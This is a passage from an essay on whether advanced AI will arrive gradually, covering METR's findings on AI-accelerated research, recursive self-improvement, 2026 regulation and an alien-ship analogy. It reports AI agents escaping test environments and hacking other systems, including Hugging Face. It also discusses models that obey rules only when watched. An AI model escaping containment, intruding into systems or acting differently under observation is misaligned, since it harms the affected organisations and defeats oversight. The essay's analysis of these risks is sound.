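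Waiting until a decade beforehand is difficult because nothing marks when the decade begins. If Patel is right to expect AI that matches the best human experts in every field by 2030, that decade began in 2020, when Hanson published his review. The nuclear example also shows how short the useful period can be. Physicists discovered in December 1938 that they could split uranium, and the United States bombed Hiroshima less than seven years later. By 2026 much of what Hanson was waiting for had arrived, because researchers had real systems to study. His reasons for delay had therefore become reasons to do the detailed work.

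### AI that does AI research

The steps may also get shorter. In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such work could design still better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Salvaggio (2026) quotes the passage in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* and treats the idea as speculative. Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek took it more seriously, warning in a 2014 article for The Independent that an "explosive transition is possible". Researchers now speak of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round.

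Part of this process has begun. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace. Lorica reports that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to help from AI, was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it, and found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. If the pace doubles, people have half as long to study each new level of ability before the next one. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

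The estimate is shaky, though. It falls from about 2 to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and was about to sell shares to the public.

There is also evidence that progress on messier work is slower. Naam compared popular forecasts with AI companies' internal records. The forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, implied that models could already complete tasks more than 100 times as long as those they managed at OpenAI and Google, and the gap was widening. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that AI is improving AI but argues that this doesn't lead to a sudden takeoff.

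Narayanan and colleagues tested AI's ability to do research more directly. They gave AI agents a few thousand dollars each and a research problem from a paper that scientists had written but not yet made public. This meant the agents could not look up the answer, and the scientists who knew the problem best could judge the results. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the agents' papers, and they see a widening gap between what AI can do when a computer can check the answer and what it can do when only a person can judge.

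That gulf may not last. In July, Narayanan thought language models were nowhere near producing great scientific insights, with a few possible exceptions in narrow fields. By the end of November, AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and proved the Riemann hypothesis. These results fit Narayanan's distinction because computers can check proofs, but they also show how far AI can advance in one field in less than five months.

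Narayanan argues in a lecture that even full automation of AI research would not transform society overnight, because the obstacles lie outside the laboratory. A new medicine, for example, may need 10 to 15 years of trials involving thousands of patients. This is a strong argument about AI's benefits and its effects on jobs, but it applies much less to harm. A company selling a drug must wait for regulators and persuade doctors to prescribe it, whereas an AI system doesn't need permission or customers to break into a power company's computers.

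In September Narayanan himself identified a limit to this reassurance. He expects that even when AI can do every well-defined task, people will still do the work that connects the tasks, which he welcomes because it lets them notice trouble and intervene. He thinks this "can break" under full recursive self-improvement, so regulators should target the closed loop of self-improvement rather than how much computing power a model uses. He quotes OpenAI's statement that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. On this view, gradual arrival depends partly on people choosing to stay involved, so they need to protect it and can't assume it when deciding how much to prepare.

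### What weak systems fail to teach

Gradual progress helps only if what people learn from each system still applies to the next. Narayanan and Kapoor's paperclip robot reveals its fault the first time it runs a red light. The same test would not catch a system that obeyed traffic laws because it could tell someone was watching. If companies discard every model that visibly misbehaves, the remaining models may be well behaved or may have faults that the tests don't reveal.

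Narayanan and Kapoor also think most of the risk comes from how people deploy AI rather than how they develop it. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so from a test environment, so a system may do damage before anyone trusts it with important work. Gradualists can reasonably answer that this accident was useful, because the agents were far short of superhuman AI, the world found out, and people could improve their defenses. According to Constantin, Hinton told The Guardian that rogue agents communicating with one another had sounded like fiction to people a few years before, and that all of it had now come true.

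Useful accidents and the best measurements are not always made public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic cut information from the assessment because it might speed up other AI developers. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that the public learns least about the findings that bear most directly on how fast AI might improve itself. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that measurement is also getting harder. As models improve, existing tests become too easy, and people have to devise harder ones before they can see how large the latest improvement was.

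Even a well-measured change may never seem alarming. For decades many researchers treated the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, as the great goal of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor write that language models can arguably pass it now, but that the test matters much less than it did because the models lack other abilities people expected to come with passing it. They compare AI researchers to mountaineers who keep reaching false summits. Moving the goal is reasonable each time, since each test turns out to measure less than people had thought. But a society that does this every time will never treat a test result as the signal to act.

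One remedy is to choose the signal in advance, as the asteroid astronomers did with their 1% threshold. AI companies have tried this too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of July 15 posed little catastrophic risk. It also says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Three centers could calculate 2024 YR4's orbit and get similar odds, but experts who see the same confidential data about an AI model can disagree about whether it has crossed a threshold.

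### What people did between 2014 and 2026

Gradual arrival gives people chances to prepare, so it matters whether they use those chances. In 2014 Hawking and his co-authors complained in The Independent that little serious research on AI's risks was happening outside a few non-profit institutes. That is no longer true, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind both employ researchers who study how training shapes a model's behavior, and METR inspects companies from outside.

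Outside checking of AI companies is still small compared with the industry. The small METR team that examined Anthropic interviewed about 15 employees, while the company, according to Salvaggio, hoped that investors would value it at $1.4 trillion. One inspection can't show how much safety work is done overall, but it gives an idea of how few outsiders examine a leading company closely.

A company's own tests can stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. This is how gradual correction is supposed to work, and it presumably cost OpenAI money. But OpenAI can change its standards, and they don't bind other developers.

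American pre-release testing is officially voluntary. An executive order in June called for a framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. A company that ignores the government's wishes now has reason to fear being forced to withdraw a model. According to The Information, the administration was refusing in early November to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't easily judge what the testing covers.

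The European Union has the clearest legal powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. These rules bind any company selling such models in Europe. On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research. If they are right, the Commission can regulate finished products but perhaps not the tests in which the agents escaped.

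The remaining measures are promises and requests. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. They promise to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to warn one another of serious incidents, but The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) notes that the call sets no deadlines or shared limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Al Jazeera reported that on November 23 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight. Governments can ignore the request. The October letter from Hinton and about 400 other scientists called for an international body on containment, but it creates no obligations unless governments set up that body.

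This record partly supports both sides. Gradualists expected institutions to respond as AI became more capable, and in 2026 they did, more forcefully than anyone would have guessed from the 2014 article. But the scientists wrote their letter after containment had failed, and the measures with legal force came twelve years after the complaint. The pace of development also counts against the gradualists. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after news broke that it had shelved GPT-6.1, while Guterres, who was asking for speed, allowed a year just to reach an agreement.

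### If one ship landed each year

In a gradual version of the analogy, one alien ship lands each year, and each crew is a little more capable than the one before. The first crew can barely hold a conversation. The sixth writes excellent software, the ninth equals the best human experts, and the tenth will surpass them.

People would be much better off with nine earlier landings than with only Russell's email, because they could study the aliens' biology and try out treaties on crews too weak to profit from breaking them. In a passage of *Human Compatible* that Hanson quotes, Russell puts the chances of controlling a superintelligent entity from outer space at "roughly zero". The earlier landings ought to improve those chances, so preparation would remove more of the risk than if the tenth ship came first, which is a reason to prepare more.

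But the lessons would come late. If one ship lands each year and it takes three years to understand a crew and pass suitable laws, the laws in force when the tenth ship lands will suit the seventh crew. If the aliens already on Earth help build the next ships, and one lands every four months, nine more ships will land in those three years. The laws in force when the tenth ship lands will then suit the first crew, which could barely hold a conversation.

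The record of earlier landings would also reassure people. After nine harmless landings, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 11 chance that the tenth will be harmful. Even that estimate assumes that the tenth ship is like the other nine, but its crew would be the first that could expect to win a conflict.

Closing the spaceport would become harder each year. By the fifth landing, some of the aliens would be running hospitals, and the firms that handled the ships would be rich. No crew would be much more capable than the last, so anyone who proposed turning away the next ship would have to explain what was different about it. It would be sensible to decide early what people must know about one crew before they let the next ship land, and who has the authority to refuse it. By the ninth landing, aliens who could argue as well as anyone would be taking part in the debate over whether to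 admit more ships.
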